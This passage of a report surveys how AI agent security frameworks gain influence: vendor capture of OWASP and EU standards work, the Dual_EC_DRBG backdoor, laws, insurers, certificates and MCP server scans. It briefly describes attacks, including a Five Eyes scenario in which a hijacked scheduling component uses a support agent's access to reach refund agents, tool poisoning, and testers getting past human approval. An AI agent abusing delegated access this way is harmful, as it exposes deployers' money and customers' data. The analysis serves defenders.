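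By March, larger security firms had bought five former sponsors. Zscaler bought SPLX, CrowdStrike bought Pangea, F5 bought Calypso AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security. OWASP presents these purchases as a sign of how much its frameworks have shaped the market. But the large firms could equally have wanted AI security products and bought these start-ups without the frameworks.

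Volunteers who joined from independent start-ups now work for the few large companies that bought those start-ups, which could concentrate influence if the volunteers stay on. After a change of control, the sponsorship terms adjust only the fee, which rises to match the new owner's size. The new owner has 60 days to pay the difference.

The OWASP AI Exchange, which says it shaped ISO/IEC 27090, has sponsors. Its sponsorship page lists the chance to "participate in the development of global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations" among the benefits. That wording suggests paid access to rule-making, though the Exchange also invites unpaid contributors, so it is unclear what the fee adds. ISO's members still vote on the resulting standard.

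### Who sits on the European committee

A company can influence a European standard in the working group that drafts it and through the national bodies that vote on it. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes the AI Act's standards, doesn't publish a list of its members, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one for *Bias baked in* (2025). The group found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then adding those whom other members' posts described as involved and a few more from sources such as conference profiles.

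| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55%. The group found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, but only one from most European companies.

The count relies on what people write about themselves, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every name. In January 2025 the European Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200 (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). If there were exactly 200, including all 143 in the count, corporations and consultancies could make up anywhere from 39% to 68% of them, depending on who the other 57 were.

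The European Commission has described the membership in two ways. In its 2025 response, it acknowledged that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, citing a March 2025 questionnaire. The European Trade Union Confederation says it chairs the task group that ran the questionnaire (ETUC, 2025).

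Both descriptions could be roughly right, because Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultants with the corporations, while a consultant filling in the questionnaire might well choose "independent". Without the consultants, the corporate share in its count is 38%. The questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

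A count by employer is a crude measure. Rob van der Veer, for example, works for a company but brought the committee text from an OWASP project. The figures also cover all of JTC 21, while a single working group drafts the cybersecurity standard.

Active participation may matter more than membership. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the standards. A multinational can join several national bodies through its local branches. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

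Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, and Microsoft hosted a plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024. The European Commission said that the national body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary. Heads of delegation also have to present their national body's agreed position. Heading delegations and hosting meetings give a company opportunities to influence the text, but they don't show that it did.

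Small organisations find it harder to take part in formal standards work. Members pay fees to their national body, experts usually cover their own travel, and a participant from one non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers, but they have no vote. Their average annual grants range from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards and cover all their standards work, not just AI. Small Business Standards also leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, so the accounting firm has some representation there.

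### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented attempt to steer JTC 21 involved ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard on AI management. An expert who worked on both the ISO and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard to make it the AI Act's quality-management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the ISO text and was also JTC 21's editor for this item.

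ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could have weighed people's rights against its own profits. Other experts objected, and the committee agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed this part of the work by more than a year. The European Commission later ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose.

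The Commission's ruling confirms the mismatch, but the account of the lobbying comes from an anonymous source. The companies also had an innocent reason to want one standard for every market, and European bodies often adopt ISO texts. The proposal would still have weakened the European standard, but the objections and the Commission's review stopped it.

The same expert said that lobbying often keeps ISO's AI standards limited to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. ISO/IEC 27090 contains only recommendations, which fits this claim, but a committee could also choose recommendations because the defences are immature.

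### What the Ombudsman found

Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 without a vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard in the Official Journal, and the European Parliament and member states can object to one it has cited.

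Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that this was not enough. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked in a letter whether the Commission had the legal means to require more openness while the standards were still in draft (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). Her decision of 25 November found no maladministration (summarised in European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more transparent.

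In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC cited their rule that working documents should stay within the participating bodies. They also pointed to the public enquiry on each draft and to extra efforts for AI, such as a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) had reported just over 100.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good argument against barring these companies, but not against publishing each expert's employer, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would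 have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

### The random number generator with a suspected backdoor

Encryption depends on secret numbers that outsiders can't guess. A generator produces a long series of such numbers from a starting value. Dual_EC_DRBG did this with two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. In simplified form, the generator works like this:

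1. It starts with a secret number, *s*.
2. It calculates *s*Q and releases most of the digits of one coordinate as its random output.
3. It calculates *s*P and uses the result as the next secret number.

Suppose the person who chose the points had first picked a number *d* and set P = *d*Q. They could recover *s*Q from the output by trying all the possibilities for the few missing digits, then multiply by *d*:

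*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

This gives the next secret number and therefore all the later output. To everyone else, P and Q look like any other two points.

Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, gives an insider's account of how Dual_EC_DRBG got into NIST's standard SP 800-90. NIST and the NSA wrote the standard together, and the NSA supplied the generator. During drafting, people noticed the possible backdoor and a slight statistical bias in the output, but the resulting changes fixed neither. NIST's standards included a way to choose the points P and Q so that anyone could verify there was no backdoor, but it seems nobody ever used it.

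According to Kelsey, NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it, and the editors ignored or played down outside criticism. One member of the committee working on a parallel standard championed the generator and wanted existing products to comply. The published standard mentioned its NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements, so readers could not easily tell how involved the agency had been.

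NIST published the standard for the random number generator in 2006, and outsiders were questioning the generator by 2007, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). About 70 government vendors were still using it in September 2013, when news reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks suggested that the NSA had planted a backdoor in it. NIST then advised everyone to stop using the generator, and announced its removal in April 2014. EPIC's *Tech Standard Dropped Because of Suspected NSA Influence* (2014) reports that NIST based the removal on its own evaluation and "a lack of public confidence in the algorithm".

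*On the Subversion of NIST by the NSA* (Schneier, 2022) quotes a paper by Nadiya Kostyuk and Susan Landau that treats the subversion as fact, while Kelsey called it an allegation. Only the NSA can know whether it kept *d*. But NIST left known flaws in a text from the NSA, which also spies on communications, and the leaks make a deliberate backdoor the most likely explanation.

In the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), outside advisers recommended that NIST hire more experts and make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when warranted. NIST planned to name every co-author, publish comments and its responses, and require public review of any algorithm from the NSA. Kelsey thought these changes might help but were mostly not enough without more independent expertise and a different culture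 at NIST.

The NSA put its name on the ten practices for agent incidents that it issued with NIST and CISA in October 2026. A backdoor would also be hard to hide in plain advice. An engineer can judge a recommendation to limit an agent's access, but with Dual_EC_DRBG, nobody could tell from the points P and Q alone whether someone knew *d*, the secret number relating them. An omission would be much harder to spot than a bad recommendation, because readers would have to know which safeguard was missing.

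### Political direction of NIST

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, so the president's administration can set its priorities. Its AI centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and later CAISSI. "Safety" disappeared from the name, and the stated aims of its agent standards programme now include American dominance of the technology.

NIST also renamed its overlay project within three weeks of the executive order on "Super Intelligence". So the administration can quickly change NIST's vocabulary and stated goals, but there is no sign yet that it has weakened a security control. An elected government can openly set a public agency's priorities without capturing it, but it would be capture if the agency then dropped useful safeguards to please favoured companies.

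When NIST publishes its draft overlay for predictive AI, readers can compare it with the January 2026 outline and look for controls that were removed without a technical reason. The overlay for agents has no such outline, so readers can't make the same comparison until NIST has published two versions. Deliberate delay would be harder to detect because NIST made its schedule depend on available resources, so outsiders could not easily tell whether officials had withheld staff from a project or it was simply late.

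### What competition corrects in vendor frameworks

Google and Amazon list their own products beside the controls they recommend, but vendors put their names on their frameworks, so readers can allow for the bias. Rivals also have a reason to point out what a vendor has missed. Microsoft publicised a gap in MCP that its own toolkit fills, and Invariant Labs was selling security tools when it disclosed tool poisoning. Both companies stood to gain, but engineers could check their claims.

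Competition between vendors does little to counter the interests they share. They all want businesses to use agents, so they have little reason to tell a small firm to do without one. No model developer has a commercial reason to argue that the seller should pay for a leak, either. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, which don't sell agents, advise using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice would rule out giving a mail agent access to tax files.

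Disclosure doesn't help with omissions either. The accounting firm can see that a framework recommends its author's product, but not that the author left out a control because it doesn't sell one. The firm could compare frameworks from companies with different products, and give more weight to anything a company publishes against its own interest, such as Microsoft's finding that its testers often got past human approval.

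### What an outsider would notice

| Process | Usually visible | Usually hidden |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's lists | Sponsors and contributors | How each company's employees voted |
| ISO and JTC 21 | The enquiry draft and the final text | Who asked for each change, and who employs them |
| NIST | Drafts, authors and many of the comments | Why a project is late or has lost priority |
| Vendor frameworks | The author and its products | Controls that the author chose to leave out |

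Outsiders noticed the OWASP conflict almost immediately. About a week after the draft came out, raesene wrote that A7 was already attracting a lot of comment. Experts suspected Dual_EC_DRBG by 2007, but NIST acted only in response to documents leaked six years later. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 became public largely because committee members spoke anonymously to a campaign group.

The accounting firm can't investigate any of this, but it can ask who gains from a recommendation. If following the recommendation means buying a particular product, the firm should look for the same advice from someone who doesn't sell one. If it only means removing the mail agent's access to the tax files, the author's motives hardly matter, because nobody makes a sale.

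## How a document becomes something a deployer must do

A deployer has to follow a security document only when a regulator, customer or insurer imposes consequences for ignoring it, or a supplier builds its requirements into a product. As of late 2026, most of the binding rules that apply to a firm using an AI agent cover general security, privacy or discrimination, while nearly all the texts written specifically about agents are voluntary.

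### How card rules gave OWASP's web list its force

Businesses that accept payment cards agree in their contracts to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Version 1.2, from 2008, required developers to guard against ten web flaws that matched OWASP's 2007 top ten. If OWASP updated its guide, merchants had to use the current version, so OWASP's volunteers could change what an online shop had to do without a vote by the card companies. Outside assessors checked the larger merchants, and smaller ones mostly assessed themselves. A merchant that failed risked fines or losing the ability to take cards.

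Later versions relied less on OWASP's guide. By 2018 it was only one of several examples of good practice, and version 4 describes the main types of attack in its own words. None of the five laws below names OWASP's AI lists.

### Laws that credit a standard, and laws that don't

| Law | Whom it affects | Role of a standard or framework | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Following a cited harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity | The cybersecurity standard is unfinished |
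| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | None needed for the reporting duty | Reporting began on 11 September 2026 |
| Texas AI law (HB 149) | Developers and deployers | A NIST profile supports one defence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Texas SB 2610 | Firms with fewer than 250 employees | A recognised framework limits damages after a breach | In force since 1 September 2025 |
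| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of software that influences important decisions | None | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |

Once the Commission has a finished cybersecurity standard to cite, the AI Act's presumption of conformity would mainly help the sellers of high-risk systems. Most customer-service agents would fall outside that category, unless they did something like assess a person's creditworthiness.

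The Cyber Resilience Act already requires a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product to warn its national response team within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Constantin reports penalties of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, and notes that the law governs products, not how a customer deploys an agent. The seller therefore has to report an exploited flaw in the agent's software, but may have nothing to report if attackers exploit a customer's decision to give the agent access to every file on a shared drive.

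Texas gives limited credit for following NIST. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) prohibits conduct such as using AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate intentionally, but creates no general duty to secure an agent. The state attorney general must give a violator 60 days to fix the problem. After that, a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one.

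A firm has a defence if it discovers its own violation through feedback from other people or through testing, including red-teaming. An internal review counts only if the firm substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's summary, describes substantial compliance as a defence by itself, but the statute requires it only when the firm finds the violation through an internal review. A deployer that finds a violation by testing its agent with hostile inputs could therefore get the same protection without following NIST.

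SB 2610, passed by the Texas Legislature (2025), offers a more useful bargain to small firms that hold sensitive personal data. If a firm had a compliant security programme at the time of a breach, the victim cannot recover exemplary damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The firm could still owe ordinary compensation. Nobody checks the programme in advance, and the firm has to prove that the programme complied after someone sues.

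The requirements rise with the size of the firm. According to Spencer Fane's *Texas Cybersecurity Safe Harbor for Small and Mid Sized Businesses*, those with fewer than 20 employees need only basic measures such as password policies and staff training. The accepted frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001 and the CIS Controls, a widely used list of safeguards. Tandem's *Texas SB 2610* also lists PCI DSS, and explains that when a framework changes, firms must update their programmes by its official deadline or within a year. If NIST added advice on agents to its Cybersecurity Framework, Texas firms that relied on it would have to update their programmes or risk losing the protection. The law would then work much like the card rules of 2008, with NIST in the role OWASP had.

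Colorado's 2024 AI act included a safe harbour for companies that followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, but the legislature removed it when it rewrote the law in 2026 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*, 2026). The 2024 act never took effect, so companies that had adopted a framework to qualify for the safe harbour never benefited from it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of the act on 27 April, about two months before it was due to start.

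The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Deployers must tell people that they use it, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, offer human review where commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years. The law does not cover routine "customer service triage". The attorney general enforces the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a firm 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless the firm acted knowingly or repeatedly.

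In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that firms have too little time to prepare. The attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw notes that this promise isn't binding. The Chamber has an obvious interest in a longer delay, but it is right that a firm can't safely plan around a statement of intent.

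Federal policy makes state laws even less certain. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that the president's December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to take steps that could lead to court challenges to state AI laws, though it doesn't itself cancel any. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Justice Department joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's old act in April, three days before the court blocked the act.

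### The Five Eyes guidance

Six agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued the May 2026 guidance on agents. The guidance is advisory. No agency checks whether deployers follow it, and deployers that ignore it face no penalty.

In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using up-to-date lists of risks, such as those from OWASP's GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS, for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone could attack a system. They also point deployers to NIST's guidance on zero trust, an approach in which systems verify every request, including those from inside the network.

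The agencies recommend OWASP's 2025 LLM list and MITRE ATLAS but warn that both focus on weaknesses of language models and may miss some attacks unique to agents. A deployer that follows their advice therefore needs to do more than work through OWASP's entries.

Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) tells clients that compliance expectations will rise and advises them to keep records of how they reduced the risks. The advice makes sense because a court or regulator may eventually ask what a reasonable business would have done, and could easily consult guidance from six government agencies. But this is a prediction, and law firms benefit when clients worry about compliance.

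Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* predicts that the guidance will spread beyond government and critical infrastructure, and compares it to the Essential Eight, a set of security measures from the Australian government. Forrester is also promoting its own framework, AEGIS. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to review the Five Eyes guidance, and in August GovTech Review linked the guidance to the gym-booking incident.

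### Government purchasing

A government can use contracts to impose requirements that it hasn't put into law. US defence contracts commonly require companies that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a set of requirements derived from NIST's main catalogue of controls. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself or hires an outside assessor. A company can lose the work if it fails, and can face a fraud claim if it lies about its compliance.

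NIST's overlay for agents could become a requirement in the same way. A federal agency could require suppliers to follow it without new legislation, and a supplier would probably build the controls into the product it sells to everyone. But the agency would need a finished text to cite, and NIST hasn't yet published a draft.

States can also set conditions for the AI agents they buy. According to Secure Privacy, the December 2025 order exempts state laws on government procurement and use of AI, so a state could set these conditions even where a general AI law might face a federal challenge.

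### Customers, auditors and insurers

Private customers work in much the same way. Before signing a contract, a large company typically sends a supplier a security questionnaire and asks for certificates or audit reports. The customer's security team checks the answers, and a supplier that can't satisfy it may lose the sale. If the answers become part of the contract, a false one can also lead to a claim for damages.

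Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* claims that ISO/IEC 42001 has moved from a voluntary standard to a vendor requirement in large companies' buying reviews. The claim is plausible, but Bright Defense sells compliance services and gives no figures to support it.

From January, Colorado's new law requires developers of covered software to give deployers information on the software's intended uses, known limitations, and how to monitor it. Bright Defense expects buyers to treat this documentation as part of procurement. It could help a deployer even if the product turns out not to be covered, since a seller that has already written the document has little reason to withhold it.

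Insurers turn advice into a duty through their application forms. They ask whether a firm has certain safeguards, then use the answers to decide whether to cover it and at what price. They may check very little until the firm makes a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, arguing that the company had misrepresented its use of multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

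An insurer could ask about agents in the same way, for instance whether a person approves every payment. A careless "yes" would be worse than having no approval policy, because the firm might pay premiums for years and then find it has no cover. AIUC-1 is more directly tied to insurance, since the company behind the standard also offers it. But there is little public evidence that ordinary cyber insurers require any of the agent frameworks as a condition of cover.

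Contracts can't always shift the risk. Colorado's new law voids terms that would make a developer pay for a deployer's own unlawful discrimination through covered software, or the reverse, with an exception for developers whose customers misuse the product. Both can still claim on insurance, so for these losses an insurer's questions may matter more than the seller's promises.

### Professional training

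Certificates for people have a weaker influence on deployers. An employer may ask for one in a job advertisement, or a customer may ask whether a supplier's staff are qualified. After the examining body has tested a candidate's knowledge, nobody checks whether the candidate changes any settings at work.

| Certificate | Main basis | Entry requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXIN AI Security Professional | OWASP AI Exchange | None | Launched in September 2026 |
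| ISC2's AI security certificate, not yet named | Surveys of what practitioners do | Four years' relevant experience, or certain ISC2 certificates | Expected in early 2027 |
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) | ISACA's own programme | A CISM or CISSP certificate | Available |

EXIN, a Dutch certification company, announced its certificate on 3 September in *Who in your organization is qualified to secure your AI?* (2026). According to EXIN's *Pioneering Independent AI Security Credentials*, candidates have 90 minutes to answer 40 questions and need 65% to pass. The exam covers six domains. Rob van der Veer of the AI Exchange designed the courseware, and EXIN developed the certificate with his employer, Software Improvement Group.

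The AI Exchange, which says it supplied text for ISO/IEC 27090, can therefore now reach deployers through an exam as well.

EXIN's advertising makes the exam sound closer to a legal requirement than it is. EXIN's *For enterprises and security teams* warns buyers that "Your AI systems will be assessed" and that attendance records are no longer an adequate answer. Elsewhere EXIN links the certificate to Article 4 of the AI Act. As originally adopted, that article requires providers and deployers to do what they can to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy, but it does not require an exam.

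ISC2, the non-profit behind the CISSP certificate, is developing its first AI security certification. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 10,000 professionals answered surveys about the work the exam should cover. ISC2 then sought 3,000 volunteers to take a trial version in December. The exam's six domains include identity and access management, incident response and testing, which are all directly relevant to agents. Because the exam is based on surveys, it will probably reflect common practice, which is useful for employers but may lag behind new attacks.

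ISACA, a professional association, opened its certificate to people who hold a senior security qualification, according to its *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*. EXIN advertises its exam's lack of prerequisites as an advantage over ISACA's certificate. EXIN's exam is therefore more accessible to a small firm's only IT employee, but a customer may reasonably give it less weight.

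### Tools that label their findings

A testing tool can make a list binding inside a company even when no outside authority requires it. Garak, the scanner that the US Defense Department's toolkit requires, tags many of its probes with codes from OWASP's LLM list. LatticeFlow links its evaluations to the Agentic Top 10. If a company sets its release process to stop when a test labelled "prompt injection" fails, its developers have to deal with that part of the list even if they have never read it.

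In this case the software does the checking, and the penalty is a blocked release or a task in someone's queue. The firm chose the rule and can switch it off. The labels also change when the lists change their numbering, so a firm that filters its results by number without the year could ignore the wrong problem.

A risk label such as "tool misuse" is only as useful as the test for it, and *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) shows how much work it takes to develop a test from a label. For tool misuse, Trent suggests checking every argument the agent passes to a tool, requiring approval for actions such as sending or paying, and keeping an inventory that names an owner for each tool. Trent also matches this advice to the Five Eyes guidance. A scanner could test whether the argument check works, but it would struggle to tell whether the named owner is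 still at the company.

### Defaults in agent products

The default settings a supplier chooses affect even deployers that never read a security document, because many customers leave most settings unchanged.

NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source program that runs agents in sandboxes, makes authentication a requirement rather than a recommendation that developers can ignore. Since version 0.1.6, released on 27 October 2026, its gateways won't start until someone has configured a way to authenticate. Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* (2026), a directory of 24 products, also reports that agents in OpenShell never see real credentials and that the program logs every decision to allow or deny an action.

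This is probably the most immediate form of enforcement, because failure comes before the agent has done any harm. But the supplier can change its defaults as easily as it set them. A week later, version 0.1.7 switched OpenShell's audit logs to a newer format, which broke setups that could read only older formats. A deployer that relied on those logs to spot attacks would have had to notice the change and update its own software.

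A default is also hard to trace to a particular document. NVIDIA's engineers may have had in mind OWASP's entry on identity abuse, NIST's work on agent identity, or a complaint from a user. Even when a supplier cites a list, its marketing department may have added the citation after the engineers finished.

### A retailer buys a customer-service agent

Suppose a Texas bicycle retailer with 180 employees buys a hosted agent to answer customers. The agent can look up orders, book repairs and issue refunds. The retailer accepts card payments, sells to a few large companies as well as to the public, and has some customers in Colorado.

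| Route | How it reaches the retailer | Document behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A compliant security programme would protect it from exemplary damages in Texas | NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001 or another accepted framework |
| Government purchasing | Indirectly, if the agent's seller also supplies federal agencies | NIST SP 800-53 |
| Customers and audits | A corporate customer sends a questionnaire, and the card contract requires payment security | ISO/IEC 42001 and PCI DSS |
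| Insurance | The renewal form asks who can approve payments | The insurer's own questions |
| Training | An employee takes EXIN's exam before the purchase | OWASP AI Exchange |
| Testing tools | A scan labels a failure as excessive agency | OWASP's LLM Top 10 |
| Product defaults | The agent arrives with a refund limit and an approval setting | The seller's own design |

The retailer will see the Five Eyes guidance only if someone there chooses to read it. It is worth reading because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attack on an agent very similar to the retailer's. In the scenario, an organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent without properly reviewing the component's permissions. The system checks the agent's access at startup and relies on that result afterwards. An attacker takes over the scheduling component,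 uses the agent's access to customer accounts, and moves on to other agents that handle billing and refunds.

The retailer's repair-booking feature could be such a component. A buyer who knew the scenario would ask the seller whether the agent checks its permissions for every request, who wrote the booking component, and whether a fault in it could give access to the refund system. Few of the binding documents in the table would prompt questions this specific. ISO/IEC 27001 would prompt the retailer to review access rights, and PCI DSS to protect card data, but someone would still have to realise that the booking tool might provide a route to the refund system.

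Colorado's law would probably not apply while the agent only answers questions and refunds returned goods. It could apply if the retailer let the agent decide which customers may pay for a bicycle in instalments, because the law covers lending. The retailer would then have to notify Colorado customers, explain refusals and offer human review. A single new tool, perhaps one the seller added in an update, could bring the agent within the law.

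None of the laws above sets a maximum refund, and neither do any of the standards. If the seller's default limit is $50 per refund, an attacker may steal a few hundred dollars before anyone notices. If there is no default limit, the retailer could lose thousands in an afternoon, even if it holds every certificate its customers asked for. The retailer should set its own limit in the payment system, where the agent can't change it. The contract should also require the seller to give notice before changing any default that affects money or access.

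## What deployers of agents actually do

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. In a 2026 scan of nearly 8,000 live MCP servers, about 40% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Figures like these come from product logs and network scans, so they are much better evidence of practice than surveys in which organisations name the frameworks they follow. But they don't show which document, if any, led a deployer to choose a setting.

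### Surveys of frameworks

In a survey reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 60% of respondents said the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, influenced their responsible AI practices. ISO/IEC 42001 (36%) and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (33%) were both new to the 2025 results. Only 12% reported no regulatory influence. The consultancy McKinsey ran the survey with Stanford University from December 2025, and the bank MUFG (2026) puts the sample at nearly 500. McKinsey sells advice on AI but has no obvious stake in which framework ranks first.

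In a sample of that size, the gap between ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework could easily be due to chance. The bigger problem is that "influence" can mean very little. A firm could truthfully say ISO/IEC 42001 influenced it because a customer once asked about the standard. Responsible AI also includes fairness and privacy, so someone who cites NIST may never have thought about an agent's permissions.

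Some of the evidence is much weaker than this. In a small poll shown beside Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, NIST's framework got 50%, a framework called MAESTRO got 20%, and OWASP's guide, Google's SAIF and MITRE ATLAS got 10% each. Every figure is a multiple of ten, so as few as ten votes could have produced them.

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) shows that firms can also meet a framework's requirements without having heard of it. Cyber Essentials is a British certification scheme based on five areas of basic security. When interviewers prompted them, 17% of businesses recognised the scheme, and only 5% held the certificate, but 24% reported having controls in all five areas. So at least 7% of businesses had the controls without having heard of the scheme. These businesses may have got the controls from an IT supplier or with software they bought.

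Organisations' claims to follow a standard also change over time. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which surveys the same organisations repeatedly, the share of businesses that said they adhere to Cyber Essentials rose from 23% to 30% between two waves. The survey also records a 31% gain and a 20% loss in adherence to at least one of the main security standards. Some organisations may have let a certificate lapse, but others probably just answered differently.

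Survey questions about specific controls are more useful. Of the UK businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had practices to manage its security risks. The share among actual users may be higher, since some of these firms were only considering AI. TechInformed reports that in a survey by the security company Check Point, 17% of organisations had broadly deployed runtime controls such as input validation and tool authorisation, and 56% had no formal security testing for generative AI applications or tested them only ad hoc. Check Point sells this kind of protection, so it benefits from results that show weak security.

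ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* suggests checking whether an organisation can quickly identify who may halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast, which is a better test than whether it has a policy. The accounting firm could have a policy on its mail agent without anyone knowing how to switch the agent off.

### Scans of MCP servers

Scans can measure how servers are set up without relying on what deployers remember or choose to report. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 candidates, then contacted each one and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 41% required no authentication, 30% used OAuth, and 29% used a static token or key, which typically works until someone revokes it.

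Three other counts measure slightly different things. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), written for the security company Astrix, examined published code. Bloomberry tracked servers that companies operate. For *Exposed by Design* (2026), Padilla, an independent researcher, searched eleven sources, including code registries, confirmed 640 live servers and tested 414 of them.

| Source | What it counts | Date | No authentication | OAuth |
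|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | Over 5,200 open-source code projects | October 2025 | 12% | 8.5% |
| Bloomberry | 1,412 company servers | February 2026 | 39% | Not given |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | May 2026 | 41% | 30% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | July 2026 | Not given | 8.2% |

The table can't show a trend, because each row covers a different population. Padilla's figure of 91.8% of servers lacking OAuth also sounds worse than it is, because it includes servers that require a static key. In Zhou and colleagues' scan, the share of servers without OAuth is about 70%.

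It is also unclear how many of the open servers matter. Of the servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. He takes this as a sign that developers deploy without a security review, but it would also happen if many of the servers were experiments. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, addresses and phone numbers.

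The 41% figure is a poor estimate of how many businesses expose client data this way, but it does show that many people skip security when it takes an extra step. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* notes that these servers are generally meant to run locally or on a trusted network, and MCP leaves authorisation optional. Padilla adds that the hosting platforms developers commonly use don't enforce authentication either.

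Servers that use OAuth can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The sample was not random, because the tests only worked on servers that let client software register itself automatically, and 96.6% had a flaw in that feature. Still, all 119 would have passed an audit that only checked whether the server used OAuth.

The scans cover only servers reachable from the public internet. A careful deployer would keep most of its servers on private networks, so the scans would miss them.

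### What users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate is not alarming by itself. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts.

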